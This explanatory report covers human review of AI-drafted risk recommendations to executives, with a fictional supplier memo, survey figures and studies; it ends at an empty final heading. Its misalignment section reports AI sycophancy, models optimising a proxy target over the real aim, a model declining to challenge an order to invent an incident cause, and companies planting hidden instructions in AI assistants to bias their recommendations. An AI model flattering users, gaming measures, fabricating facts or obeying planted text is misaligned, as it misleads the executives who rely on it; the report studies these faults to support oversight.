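# Human review of AI-generated recommendations to executives in corporate risk management

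## What the AI system drafts and what the reviewer is asked to do

Human review is a control for companies that use an AI system to draft recommendations to executives. The system is usually a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and writes in ordinary language. It uses the company's risk data to propose a course of action, with reasons and figures. A recommendation becomes an action plan once it has steps, owners, costs and dates. A reviewer examines the draft before an approver decides whether to act on it. In a small company, one person may do both jobs.

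### Risk management in a company

A company's risks are the events that could keep it from achieving its aims, such as a fraud, a fire at a plant, a customer who does not pay or a supplier that goes bankrupt. The official *Statements of Position* of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional body, divide the work of dealing with them into five activities: identifying, assessing, managing, monitoring and reporting.

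The working document is the risk register, which lists each risk with its cause, its owner and the measures already in place. Each entry also has two judgements, likelihood and impact. Likelihood is the chance that the event happens within a stated period. Impact is the damage if it does, expressed in money where possible and otherwise on a scale such as 1 to 5. Multiplying likelihood by impact in money gives the expected loss. For example, a 2% chance of losing €10 million this year gives an expected loss of €200,000. This is the average loss over many repetitions of the same year, but in the actual year the company loses either nothing or €10 million.

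For that reason, a company cannot decide what to do from expected loss alone. The board also sets a risk appetite, the kinds and amounts of risk that it will accept. A company may refuse the risk in the example if a single €10 million loss would bankrupt it, no matter how small the expected loss is.

Management then picks a response. Open Exam Prep's *Core Workflows and Decision Points* (2026), a study guide for audit exams, gives the standard list: accept, avoid, reduce, or share, which many people call transfer. A company worried about fire in an old warehouse can close it (avoid), fit sprinklers (reduce), insure the building (share), or carry on and bear any loss (accept). The remaining risk should fit the company's risk appetite.

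Reviewers often have no written risk appetite to compare a recommendation with, so they may have to judge it against a limit that the board has never put into its plans. AICPA & CIMA's *Rising Risk Complexity Outpaces Organizations' Strategic Readiness* (2026) reports a survey of 331 executives and board-level leaders that North Carolina State University and the AICPA conducted in the second quarter of 2026. Only 29% had formally stated their risk appetite in strategic planning, and 30% called their risk oversight mature or robust.

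*The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises how the model, which the IIA reissued in July 2026, divides responsibilities. Business units, the first line, take and own the risks and run the controls. The second line, mostly risk and compliance staff, provides expertise and monitors and challenges the business units. Internal audit, the third line, gives independent assurance that the arrangements work. It may advise but makes no management decisions. Executives choose the responses to risks, and the board oversees the whole arrangement.

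The role of the second line is contested. GRC Report's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* argues that risk departments mainly support decisions rather than provide assurance. This argument is somewhat persuasive where a risk department runs the drafting system, because the same people then produce the advice and are responsible for challenging it.

### From risk data to an action plan

*Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the components of these systems for banks and insurers, and a manufacturer would use much the same ones. The system takes in signals and documents, makes estimates, ranks the options and drafts a memo. A person can step in at every stage, but human review usually comes only at the end.

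Signals are any information that might show a risk is changing, such as late deliveries, a falling credit rating, an incident report or a news item. Much of this is free text, which older software handled badly. In *GenAI on Wall Street*, Shen (2025) gives the example of two traders' chat messages that request the same stock option with different abbreviations in a different order. An experienced salesperson sees at once that they match, but it is very hard to write a conventional program that handles every such variant. An LLM can turn both messages into the same set of fields.

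The AI system will get some fields wrong. Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025), in *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, tested this step on 3,000 simulated claims for injuries at work. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, read each description and returned the main body part injured, the cause, and the number of body parts involved. On 100 claims they labelled by hand, the model's answer fell into the right category 91% of the time for the body part and 83% for the cause. Current models would probably do better. But the table alone doesn't show which labels are wrong, so this is a good place for a person to check a sample against the original text.

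Information that never enters the system is harder to notice. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey by Airmic, the British association of risk and insurance managers, nearly half of the respondents worked with several largely disconnected systems. A drafting system with access to only some of them can't use the data in the rest. Someone who knows the business can ask for the list of data feeds and identify the missing ones.

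The system draws on documents through retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a chosen collection and gives the model the passages that best match the question, so the model can answer from contracts, policies and audit reports that were not in its training data. Shen imagines a compliance officer with 42 separate procedures for halting automated trading, who asks for one common standard, saves a week of reading and gives the output only "a very light retouch". Mao and colleagues give reasons for closer review. Performance may drop when documents are long, when the search misses some of them or when the terms are highly specialised, and models can produce unsupported statements and invented citations. People can intervene at two points. Somebody decides which folders belong in the collection and which version of a contract is in force, and a reviewer can later open the passage behind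 any claim.

For estimates, the designs that Mao and colleagues consider strongest have the LLM interpret the task and select a tool, such as a database or a statistical library. The tool does the calculation, and the LLM puts the result into words. Hatzesberger and Nonneman likewise used the LLM to supply the fields and a separate statistical model, which combines many small decision trees, to predict what each claim would cost. With the extra fields, that model explained 48% of the variation in (log) costs among claims not used to train it, compared with 22% without them. Even imperfect labels therefore improved the estimates a good deal, but about half of the variation remained unexplained. A single figure in a memo shows an executive neither the improvement nor the remaining uncertainty.

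Keeping calculation separate from writing also lets a reviewer rerun a calculation with different inputs, which isn't possible for a percentage that the LLM wrote directly into a sentence. It helps to find out whether a figure was calculated or simply written by the LLM before arguing about whether it is too high.

Once each option has a likelihood, an impact and a cost, the system can rank the options, for instance by the expected loss each removes per euro spent. The ranking depends heavily on which options are listed and what counts as a cost. A risk manager can decide both before the system runs, and can afterwards add an option or remove one that the board has already refused.

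Finally, the LLM writes the memo. Mao and colleagues point out that the same system can use the same data to produce a brief overview for executives and a more detailed explanation for analysts. The chief executive will want the overview, but the detailed explanation is more useful to a reviewer. Review normally happens at this stage, when the text already reflects every choice made in the earlier stages.

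Some systems also act after drafting the memo. Mao and colleagues call a system an assistant if it mainly recommends or drafts, and an agent if it performs a sequence of actions toward an objective. An agent with access to the purchasing software could cancel orders by itself. The last point where a person can intervene is then a software block that holds the action until someone releases it.

### How far risk departments use such systems

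Chatbots are common in risk departments, but AI systems that advise executives are still rare. EY's *Shifting priorities* (2026) has the most detailed figures. EY, which sells risk consulting, and the Institute of International Finance, the financial industry's association, surveyed chief risk officers or other senior risk executives at 101 banks in 31 countries between September and November 2025. Of the banks, 72% called their use of AI in risk management limited. Only 12% said they were already seeing benefits, compared with 33% of the banks that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. General chatbots were among the main uses at 67% of banks, and detection of fraud and financial crime at 61%.

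The category closest to drafting action plans is strategic decision support, which covers compiling risk information and planning scenarios for the leadership. Only 11% of the banks counted it among their main uses, while 35% had plans for it. The 11% probably understates the practice, because a risk manager who pastes the risk register into a chatbot and asks for a plan for the finance chief would most likely be counted under chatbots. The survey answers are also a year old.

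Outside banking, the samples are smaller. Airmic received 53 responses in April 2026 to a survey sponsored by the risk-software company Riskonnect. About 26% had adopted generative AI, more than a quarter used no AI, and a similar share had seen no measurable value from it yet. With so few responses, the 26% could be off by about twelve points either way by chance alone. In March and April 2026, Onspring, another software company, surveyed 126 people in North America who work in or with governance, risk and compliance. According to Smart Industry's *AI has yet to reach full adoption across most GRC teams* (2026), 44.4% were experimenting or running pilots, 25.4% used AI for specific tasks, 13.5% had it embedded across their workflows and 16.7% did not use it.

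Other surveys give higher figures. KPMG (2026), also a consultancy, found that 98% of respondents to its own survey credited "digital acceleration such as AI and advanced analytics" with improving their risk work, but the question is so broad that a company could say yes on the strength of a good dashboard. Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026* (2026), from a research firm that asked 301 risk leaders, places AI in its "full deployment stage", but adds that gaps in trust and data hold back wider use. The high and low figures can both be true if most use is shallow, as *Four in five banks use AI to manage op risks*, on the trade site Risk.net, suggests. It reports that 81% of banks use AI in at least one area of operational risk, mostly as an experiment. *Risk managers go softly-softly on AI adoption* (Ye, 2026), on the same site, reported in September that teams responsible for company-wide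 risk were still testing most of their uses of AI.

Firms that sell software or advice benefit from findings that everyone has started adopting AI and hardly anyone has finished, so those findings deserve some suspicion. But publishers that sell news and data get similar results. In Central Banking's *Benchmarks data reveals AI use gap in risk management*, 39.6% of 48 respondents from central banks' risk departments used no AI, and the rest used it mostly for research, drafting documents or transcribing recordings.

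### Where the person stands

Companies use the phrase "human oversight" for arrangements that differ in what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, no change takes effect until a person approves it. Until then, the contract stays in force, or the money stays in the account.

A "human on the loop" watches the system act and can stop it, but if that person is away, the action goes through. For example, a treasurer might monitor alerts while a system moves cash between a company's accounts. A less involved person only sets the rules, such as a ceiling of €20,000 per order, and looks at a summary once a month, so they don't see any case before it takes effect.

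Human-in-the-loop review suits recommendations to executives because the decisions are few, large and often hard to undo. But a reviewer who has forty drafts to clear in a day and a button that approves them all isn't really reviewing them, even if the process is labeled "human in the loop". Agents will also push companies toward monitoring. In a separate survey of AI use across financial firms, which EY cites, 23% of institutions already had agents in production.

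Human review helps only if the reviewer's judgement adds something to the draft. The main obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, which psychologists have measured in experiments. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on the system's wrong advice. For example, the draft recommends cancelling an insurance policy because the LLM misread an exclusion, and the finance chief cancels it. An omission error is missing something because the system did not raise it. If no data feed covers flooding, the draft doesn't mention floods, and perhaps nobody at the meeting thinks of them. Review is weaker against omission errors, since a reviewer can check every sentence in a draft without considering the risks it leaves out.

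Anchoring is the influence of a first number on later estimates. A reviewer who sees a loss estimate of €30 million in a draft before making their own will tend to choose a figure closer to €30 million than a colleague who never saw the draft would.

In algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, people reject good automated advice because it is automated. The harm is harder to see, because nobody files an incident report when a risk officer rejects a sound plan. The uneven performance of AI systems probably contributes to both tendencies. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls their capabilities "jagged", meaning that a leading system may excel at a difficult task and fail at a simpler one. A reviewer may therefore trust a simple statement because the analysis above it was clever, or stop trusting a clever analysis after catching a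 simple mistake.

### The supplier memo

In this fictional example, a manufacturer's AI system has drafted the following memo for the company's executives, and the reviewer is opening it for the first time.

> We recommend ending the contract with our present supplier within 60 days and moving all volume to one cheaper supplier. The present supplier has an 18% chance of failing. If it does, we lose €50 million, so the expected loss is €9 million. Switching costs €4 million.

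The multiplication is correct, and on these figures switching costs less than half of the expected loss. In risk register terms, the proposal is to avoid the risk of this supplier's failure by ending the relationship. The manufacturer keeps a human in the loop, so the contract stands until the approver signs. First, the reviewer must tell the approver whether the facts and figures are correct, and whether the action follows from them and fits the board's risk appetite. So far the reviewer has seen only a few lines of text, not the contracts, data or calculations behind them.

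## The faults a reviewer has to find

The supplier memo might contain an invented fact, a biased estimate, or standard advice that ignores the company's situation. It might also leave out a better option, or serve an aim that isn't the company's. These faults run roughly from easiest to hardest to spot. A reviewer can catch an invented fact by looking it up, but a recommendation that serves the wrong aim may contain no false statements.

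### Wrong or invented facts

An invented source, quotation or figure is usually called a hallucination. One of the best-documented business cases is a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for Australia's employment department. The department hired Deloitte in December 2024 to examine the IT system behind automatic penalties for people on welfare. The 237-page report cost A$440,000 and appeared in July 2025.

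According to the Associated Press (2025), Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed a reference to a nonexistent book attributed to a law professor at the same university. Rudge had never heard of the book, and its title seemed to lie outside the professor's field. Rudge found up to 20 errors and alerted the media. One was an invented quotation attributed to a federal judge. Rudge considered it more serious than the false references because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department obeyed the law.

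The reference looked normal to a reader from outside the field, with a publisher, a year and page numbers. The list of errors a journalist sent to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations also included a real article cited under the wrong title. Deloitte had cited it to support design principles for the IT system, but according to the journalist, the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Correcting the title wouldn't fix that, so a reviewer has to check that the source exists and read the cited passage.

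In a letter released by the Department of Finance, Deloitte traced the errors to the end of the project. Staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. They reviewed the output but caught only some of the errors. This explanation may be incomplete, because formatting alone is unlikely to cause an article to be cited for the wrong point. Rudge believed that Deloitte had cited academics' work without reading it. In October 2025 Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Whatever the full explanation, it is risky to put a draft through an AI tool again for final edits after reviewing it.

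The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a political party's press release, put the refund at A$97,587, less than a quarter of the fee. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review of the whole document, and a corrected version came out in October. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records more corrections in February 2026. Deloitte and the department kept the recommendations unchanged throughout, which makes sense if the false references supported nothing important. This suggests that a reviewer with little time should start with the facts that would change the decision, which in the supplier memo include the size of the loss and the terms for ending the contract.

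Similar cases have continued. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described fake studies attributed to real researchers in a healthcare report for a Canadian province. In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after UBS, the NHS and others disputed its claims about them (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* covers several PwC reports from 2024 to 2026. In November, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reported an accusation involving as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

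The cases show that invented facts still get past the checks of large firms that sell advice on risk, though not how often current models invent facts, since a firm may have used an old or cheap one. In the Deloitte and KPMG cases, people who knew the subject raised the alarm: a specialist in welfare law, and the organisations that the report described. A company can likewise send each important fact to the person it concerns. The buyer who deals with the supplier would probably spot a wrong notice period faster than a risk analyst.

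### Biased estimates

A biased estimate is harder to spot because the reviewer has no correct figure to look up. Whether the supplier fails or survives, the outcome won't prove that 18% was wrong. The bias shows only over many estimates, so the evidence comes from forecasting experiments.

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, tested how GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, forecasts from past figures. In 1,283 contests, they gave it 12 weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank the stocks for the following week. The latest week's return influenced the model's ranking more than ten times as much as the previous week's, compared with about three times as much for human forecasters in the same contests. The model favoured stocks that had just risen, but these tended to fall back a little, so it tended to rank the stocks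 in the wrong order.

The pattern stayed much the same when the researchers relabelled the numbers as changes in cash flow, so the fault is probably not limited to share prices. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) reports something similar in a task closer to a manufacturer's work, where a seller must order stock before knowing the demand. The models adjusted their orders towards recent demand more than people do. A system that reads a supplier's delivery record could well treat two bad months as the start of a collapse.

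GPT-4o's ranges were also too narrow. Chen and colleagues gave the model up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asked for a range that should contain the next month's return 80% of the time. The return fell inside the range in only 69.3% of 485 usable forecasts. A much simpler method, using the range of past returns after dropping the lowest and highest tenths, would have reached 78.0%.

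Most of the misses were returns above the high figure, which occurred in 19.3% of cases when they should have occurred in 10%. Losses from fire or fraud also include a few very large values, so the same error in a loss estimate could leave out the losses that matter most to a board. Chen and colleagues did not test such losses.

A general instruction to avoid human biases made little difference. Including a summary of research on this particular bias in the prompt reduced the reliance on recent returns by roughly 30%, but whoever writes the prompt has to know about the bias in advance.

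A reviewer shouldn't simply substitute a personal guess, though. In an earlier survey that Chen and colleagues cite, finance chiefs gave 80% ranges for the stock market's return, and the actual return fell within those ranges only 36% of the time. The comparison is inexact because the executives forecast the whole market, while the model forecast single stocks and was given the past data. But the survey suggests that the company's own records are a better check on a range than a senior person's instinct.

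Newer models do better at this, though their ranges are still too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that ranges meant to contain the right answer 99% of the time did so only 65% of the time. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 more recent models on 1,000 questions about quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search older news articles, and had to give ranges with a 90% chance of containing the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.1% of its ranges containing the answer, and DeepSeek v3.2 did worst, with 61.5%.

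Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google outperformed their predecessors, and models released since then have probably improved further. Coverage was worst for large numbers. Most models stayed below 65% when the answer was above 100,000, and loss estimates in euros are often that large. But the models gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off, so an unusually wide range in a draft is a useful warning, even if it should be wider still.

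The supplier memo gives no range. On the memo's figures, switching costs €4 million, which is 8% of the possible €50 million loss, so it pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than 8 percentage points. A reviewer would want to know how many years of data the 18% is based on, and whether it would drop sharply without the latest few months.

### Standard advice whatever the situation

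An estimate at least refers to something measurable. Advice can be reasonable in general and wrong for one company, and it will read well either way. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, looked for this fault by making models choose between two strategies. They used seven such choices:

- exploring new markets or exploiting the existing business
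- centralising or decentralising authority
- short-term or long-term performance
- competing or collaborating with other firms
- radical or incremental innovation
- differentiation (a distinctive product) or commoditisation (a standard product at low cost)
- automation (replacing workers) or augmentation (giving them better tools)

The researchers put the choices to ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Mistral and GPT-5, with 50 runs per model. They accessed GPT-5 through its API. The models' answers clustered on the same side for most of the choices, strongly favoring differentiation, augmentation and the long term. They split only on the choice between exploring and exploiting.

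In over 15,000 further trials with ChatGPT, the researchers varied the prompt, for instance by asking for pros and cons, telling the model that it was the manager, or promising a reward. For differentiation and augmentation, no variation changed the share of favoured answers by as much as 2%. For the other five choices, the share changed by 22% on average, in either direction, mostly because of the order of the options. Reversing the order made the favoured answer 19% less likely. In another 15,000 or more trials, the researchers added context, from a one-line mention of the industry to a detailed description of the organisation. This shifted the answers by only 11% on average, again in either direction.

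Romasanta and colleagues conclude that LLMs give fashionable advice regardless of the case, and they blame the business writing in the training data. But their questions force a choice between two options with no right answer, so the results can show only that the models lean one way. They assume that a neutral model would choose each option about half the time, but there is no good reason to expect sound advice to split evenly. Experienced managers who knew nothing else about a company might also prefer the long term, and the article gives no figures on how managers would answer the same questions.

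The context trials are better evidence. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that the researchers expected varied answers if the models were using the details of each situation. A shift of 11% looks small when the companies range from technology startups to banks. Still, a description of an industry may not include the fact that ought to settle the question. A stricter test would add such a fact, for instance that the company has only four months of cash, and check whether the model still recommends focusing on the long term.

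The clearest sign of an error is a recommendation that changes when two options switch places. Their order has nothing to do with the company, so the facts of the case did not determine the recommendation. A reviewer can test for this in a few minutes, ideally with several runs in each order, because answers vary a little between runs.

When the researchers let ChatGPT answer freely, it often recommended both options. They call this the "hybrid trap", since a company that tries to be both distinctive and cheap may end up as neither. The criticism is fair for some strategic choices but applies less well to risk management, where combining measures is normal. For example, a manufacturer can keep its current supplier and add a second one. A recommendation to do both becomes suspicious when it has no budget, or when the two measures need the same people at the same time.

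Romasanta and colleagues compared models of about the same age, so their results don't show whether newer models have this fault less often. They warn that the biases can change with each update, so a reviewer who has learned to expect one may be looking for the wrong one a few months later. A more lasting check is to ask whether the reasons in the memo would fit a competitor just as well. If they would, the system probably made little use of the company's data.

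### Missing options and evidence

The supplier memo compares two options, leaving the supplier and staying. It leaves out adding a second supplier, stocking more parts, and insuring against a supplier's failure. An approver who reads only the memo will probably choose between those two options, even with the authority to choose something else.

The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) argues that much of a decision happens before anyone approves it. Ranking determines which option gets attention first, and filtering hides some options and evidence. The default goes ahead unless someone objects, which takes extra work when the deadline is close. The person who signs is accountable for a choice the system has largely shaped. The article is an opinion piece by an executive, Tony Bader, and does not measure how often this happens.

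The problem is partly an old one, since human analysts also rank and filter before the chief executive sees anything. But an executive can ask an analyst what they left out and why. Analysts also differ in what they overlook, whereas departments that use the same AI system may all have the same gap. Bader makes the related point that teams may converge around the same assumptions. Companies already have a remedy in the second line, whose staff can propose their own options.

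Missing evidence can be just as hard to notice. For *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) wrote 30 business scenarios, each with three gaps, contradictions or vague terms. Management academics supplied answers to resolve these problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended an action for each scenario with none, two or all three of the problems resolved, and another LLM scored the recommendations from 1 to 5.

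With full information, the score for respecting the constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53. The score for actionability, meaning how clear and practical the plan was, did not change significantly, so a plan based on guesses looked about as ready to carry out as one based on answers. In one scenario, the model had no information about what a coming summit on AI safety would decide, so it built the "likely outcomes" into its reasons. Nearly all plans got high marks for actionability, both from the LLM and from the 16 managers who checked a sample, which limits what the scores can show. It also means a reviewer can learn very little from clear steps, owners and dates about whether the system had the information it needed.

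In the supplier memo, the most important missing figure is the chance that the new supplier fails. If it is 10% and the loss would again be €50 million, the expected loss would fall from €9 million to €5 million, and the €4 million saving would only just cover the cost of switching. Above 10%, the company would lose money by following the recommendation, even though every figure in the memo is correct.

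A reviewer can quickly find missing options by checking a memo against the four standard responses to a risk (accept, avoid, reduce, share). A memo that considers only one or two of them needs an explanation. Bader recommends that companies record what the system ranked, filtered, summarised and set as the default. This record helps a reviewer find options that the system considered and dropped, but not options that never came up. A newer model won't make up for a missing data feed.

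### Misaligned recommendations

A misaligned recommendation serves an aim other than the company's stated one. Misalignment is the hardest fault to see because the facts may be right, the estimate fair and the list of options complete, and the reader may like the result.

One cause is sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with or flatter the user. If a chief executive asks for the case for leaving a supplier, the system can build a persuasive one from true facts, but it might build an equally persuasive case for staying if asked for that instead. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared 102 models from 17 companies, and every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations. There has been no significant trend since 2024, so newer models do not seem less sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research on personal advice in which AI systems endorsed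 users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

The effect on decisions is less clear. The experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that people's choices became less polarised on average after they received the sycophantic advice, perhaps because even a slanted list contains some objections they had not thought of. This is mildly reassuring for an executive who uses a chatbot alone, but less so for a board, because the directors read the memo without seeing the question that produced it.

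*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) proposes that sycophancy can arise and persist even if nobody rewards agreement, because people check a report less carefully when it confirms what they expected. If this is right, a company should check a welcome recommendation at least as carefully as a surprising one, though in practice the surprising one probably gets most of the attention.

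A system can also optimise a measure instead of the aim behind it. Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested this with a product meant to relieve loneliness around the world. The prompt gave the aim as broad market adoption but defined that as 100 users in the first month. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 built their plans on this target, which was far too low for the aim. Only Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged the contradiction.

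The models coped better with more obvious problems. One order, to move half of the customers from bottles to tubes and keep bottle sales at 100%, was arithmetically impossible. Gemini and Claude challenged it openly, while GPT-5.1 noted the problem but tried to comply anyway. Every model except DeepSeek clearly challenged an order to invent the cause of an incident for a customer report. Each model faced only one scenario of each kind, so these results don't show how often such failures occur. But they suggest that reviewers should worry more about a plausible target that doesn't serve its purpose than about an outrageous order.

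Risk registers make this fault easy to commit. Suppose the drafting system has to reduce the total expected loss in the register. Ending the contract removes the present supplier's €9 million entry. If nobody has yet added an entry for the new supplier, the total falls by the full €9 million, although much of the risk has only moved to a company the manufacturer knows less well.

The remaining cause lies outside the company. Microsoft (2026) found that 31 companies in 14 industries had tried to plant hidden instructions in AI assistants, so that the assistants would later recommend those companies or treat them as trusted sources. The companies put the instructions behind buttons that offered an AI summary. Text hidden in a brochure or tender document could serve the same purpose. Microsoft counted attempts and didn't establish how many recommendations changed as a result. Still, a reviewer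 should be suspicious when a draft favours one vendor and the support for it comes mostly from that vendor's own material.

To detect any of these causes, a reviewer needs to see the system's inputs, including the executive's question. *The Price of Agreement* (2026), on AI agents in finance, proposes recording both whether the model got the right answer and whether it acknowledged the influence of biased material. If a wrong answer includes an acknowledgement, the reviewer can follow it up. If it doesn't, the reviewer can rerun the task with a neutral question, or without the vendor's documents, and see whether the recommendation changes.

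The table lists the faults from the easiest to the hardest to see, with the three causes of misalignment in separate rows.

| Fault | Sign | What the reviewer needs in order to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented facts | A source nobody in the field knows; a quotation or figure that isn't in the cited passage | The original documents, and someone who knows the subject |
| Biased estimates | A figure that follows the latest few months; a narrow range or none | Several years of the company's own data, and the calculation |
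| Standard advice | Reasons that would fit a competitor equally well; a different answer when the options change places | The ability to rerun the task with the order reversed or a decisive fact changed |
| Missing options and evidence | Only one or two of the four standard responses; no figures for the risks of the new course | A record of what the system ranked and filtered out, and knowledge of the business |
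| Misaligned: agreement with the executive | A conclusion that matches the executive's known preference, with few objections | The original question, and a second run with a neutral one |
| Misaligned: measure instead of aim | A target that the plan can meet while the company's real problem remains | The stated aim and the board's risk appetite, in writing |
| Misaligned: planted text | One vendor favoured, mostly on the strength of its own material | The source documents, independent information on the vendor, and a run without its material |

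## Choosing who reviews what, and with what authority

A company has to sort its AI system's recommendations before it decides who reviews them. The system that drafted the supplier memo may propose an extra order of packaging the same day. If both drafts go to the finance chief, reviewing the packaging order takes time away from the supplier decision, which could cost €50 million.

### Sorting by stakes

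Four questions are enough to decide who should review most drafts and with what authority. How much could the company lose by following the advice if it is wrong? Can it undo the action? How soon must it decide? Can somebody check the facts in that time? The table applies these questions to four recommendations the manufacturer might receive, using invented figures.

| Recommendation | Loss if the advice is wrong | Can the company undo it? | Time to decide | Can a reviewer check the facts? | Review |
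|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order €15,000 of extra packaging | €15,000 at most | Mostly, by using the stock later | A week | Yes, in the stock records | Check a sample of such orders |
| Move €6 million to another bank tonight because the present bank's credit rating has collapsed | About €3,000 in fees and interest | Yes, the next day | Four hours | Only the rating | One approver now, a full review in the morning |
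| End the supplier contract and move to one cheaper supplier | €50 million if the new supplier fails | Hardly, once notice has gone out | Several weeks | The contract and switching costs, but only part of the 18% | Second line, then two approvers |
| Let a plant's flood insurance lapse to save €120,000 a year | €30 million | Not after a flood | Five weeks | Yes, in the policy and flood maps | Second line, then the board |

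The insurance example shows why the price of an action is a poor guide to its stakes. A rule that sends only items above €250,000 to senior people would treat the insurance as a minor saving. *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* (Gillespie, 2026) describes a survey of American executives by the software company Zapier. In the survey, 49% said their companies set approval thresholds by dollar value or business impact, 52% considered whether an action can be undone, and 66% considered regulatory or compliance requirements.

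The bank transfer involves a large sum but needs the lighter review. Moving the money by mistake costs about €3,000, while waiting until morning could cost much of the €6 million if the bank fails overnight. A company can act first and review later when the action is cheap to reverse. The transfer qualifies only if the money goes to an account the company already owns, because fraudsters commonly send urgent requests to pay a new account.

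The supplier memo involves the largest potential loss but doesn't go to the board in this example. The manufacturer already depends on a supplier whose failure would cost €50 million, and following the memo's recommendation would replace that exposure with a similar one. Letting the insurance lapse would add a €30 million exposure that the company doesn't have today, so the board has to decide whether it fits the company's risk appetite.

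If nobody can check an important fact in time, the company can often take a smaller action that depends less on that fact. For example, it could give a new supplier a tenth of the volume for three months before ending the old supplier's contract.

Recommendations can get the wrong level of review in two ways. First, related recommendations may look small individually but add up to a large sum. Thirty packaging orders of €15,000 come to €450,000, so the rule should count related recommendations together. Second, the person who wants a plan may describe it as routine, so someone else should assign the level of review, and shouldn't simply accept a level that the drafting system proposes.

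### Five ways to arrange the review

A single approver is the cheapest and quickest arrangement. A purchasing manager can catch a wrong notice period or an unrealistic price in well under an hour. The arrangement fails when the approver is also the person who asked for the plan, because nobody has a reason to look for arguments against it. It also tends to weaken with repetition, since someone who has approved two hundred sound drafts will probably read the next one faster.

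Two-person approval protects better against one careless or dishonest individual, but it takes at least twice the working time, and the draft waits for the slower reviewer. It usually fails because each signer relies on the other. A company can reduce this by giving them different jobs. For the supplier memo, the head of purchasing could check the contract and the new supplier's capacity while the finance chief checks the €50 million and the 18%. Neither should see the other's verdict before writing their own. Even then, both may miss an option that the memo leaves out.

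Second-line challenge is better at finding missing options. It works best before the executive sees the draft, because a welcome recommendation is harder to give up once the executive has read it and perhaps mentioned it to colleagues. It takes several days of specialists' time, which rules it out for urgent decisions. It is weak if the risk department runs the drafting system, or if the reviewers' objections are put in an appendix that the executive doesn't read.

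A committee or board can compare the recommendation with the company's other risks and with its risk appetite. Only the board, among these reviewers, has authority over the chief executive, which matters when the chief executive wants the plan. But a board decision can take weeks, and directors usually see a summary, so they are badly placed to find an invented figure. Each director may also assume that somebody else has checked the numbers. Board approval therefore works better after a detailed review than as a substitute for one.

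For low-stakes items, a company can let the actions go ahead and check a random sample afterwards. This takes little effort and can uncover a fault that recurs in many drafts, such as a wrong price list. But it won't stop an individual bad order from going through, and it can miss rarer faults. If one draft in 20 has a particular error, a random sample of 20 will miss it about a third of the time. Reviewers should also check whether any recommendation in the sample was too serious to be classed as low-stakes.

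### Checking the finished memo or each stage of drafting

Instead of reviewing only the finished memo, a company can stop the system at several points and have a person check the intermediate result.

*Towards automated data analysis* (Rodis, 2026) proposes a four-stage design for risk analysis in which a human supervisor checks each stage before the next begins. First, an LLM reads a description of the data and suggests ways to group similar cases. It then writes the code for each method. A person or an agent runs the code, and finally the LLM interprets the results and rates the risks. Each stage starts a new session with the model so failed attempts don't influence later work.

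Rodis tried the design with Gemini 3.0 Pro on records of 1.2 million electricity accounts in Greece to estimate which customers might be stealing power. Inspectors had confirmed 3,842 cases. The checkpoints exposed a script that needed too much memory and a final report that merged the results without rating individual accounts. The supervisor had the model correct both. These faults were fairly easy to see, and a reviewer at the end would surely have noticed the missing ratings.

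The ranking involved a less visible choice. The model proposed to flag an account each time one of its four methods put it among the riskiest fifth, and then to rank accounts mainly by number of flags. An account that one method rates as extremely risky therefore ranks below an account that two methods place just inside the top fifth. Whether that is sensible depends on what the electricity company most wants to find, but someone who receives only the finished list would have no reason to ask about it. This is the best argument for checkpoints, although a demonstration on one dataset can't establish whether four checks catch more problems than one thorough check at the end.

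Checkpoints also make supervisors less independent. A supervisor who has corrected the data, the code and the ranking has partly produced the result, and people are poor judges of their own work. The draft also has to wait at each stage until someone is free to review it.

For a large, one-off decision such as the supplier memo, two checks are probably a good compromise. Someone who knows the business reviews the list of options before the system ranks them, and a different person reviews the finished memo. For a report the system produces every week, it makes more sense to check the data feeds and calculations thoroughly at the start, and again whenever someone changes them.

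### What a reviewer needs

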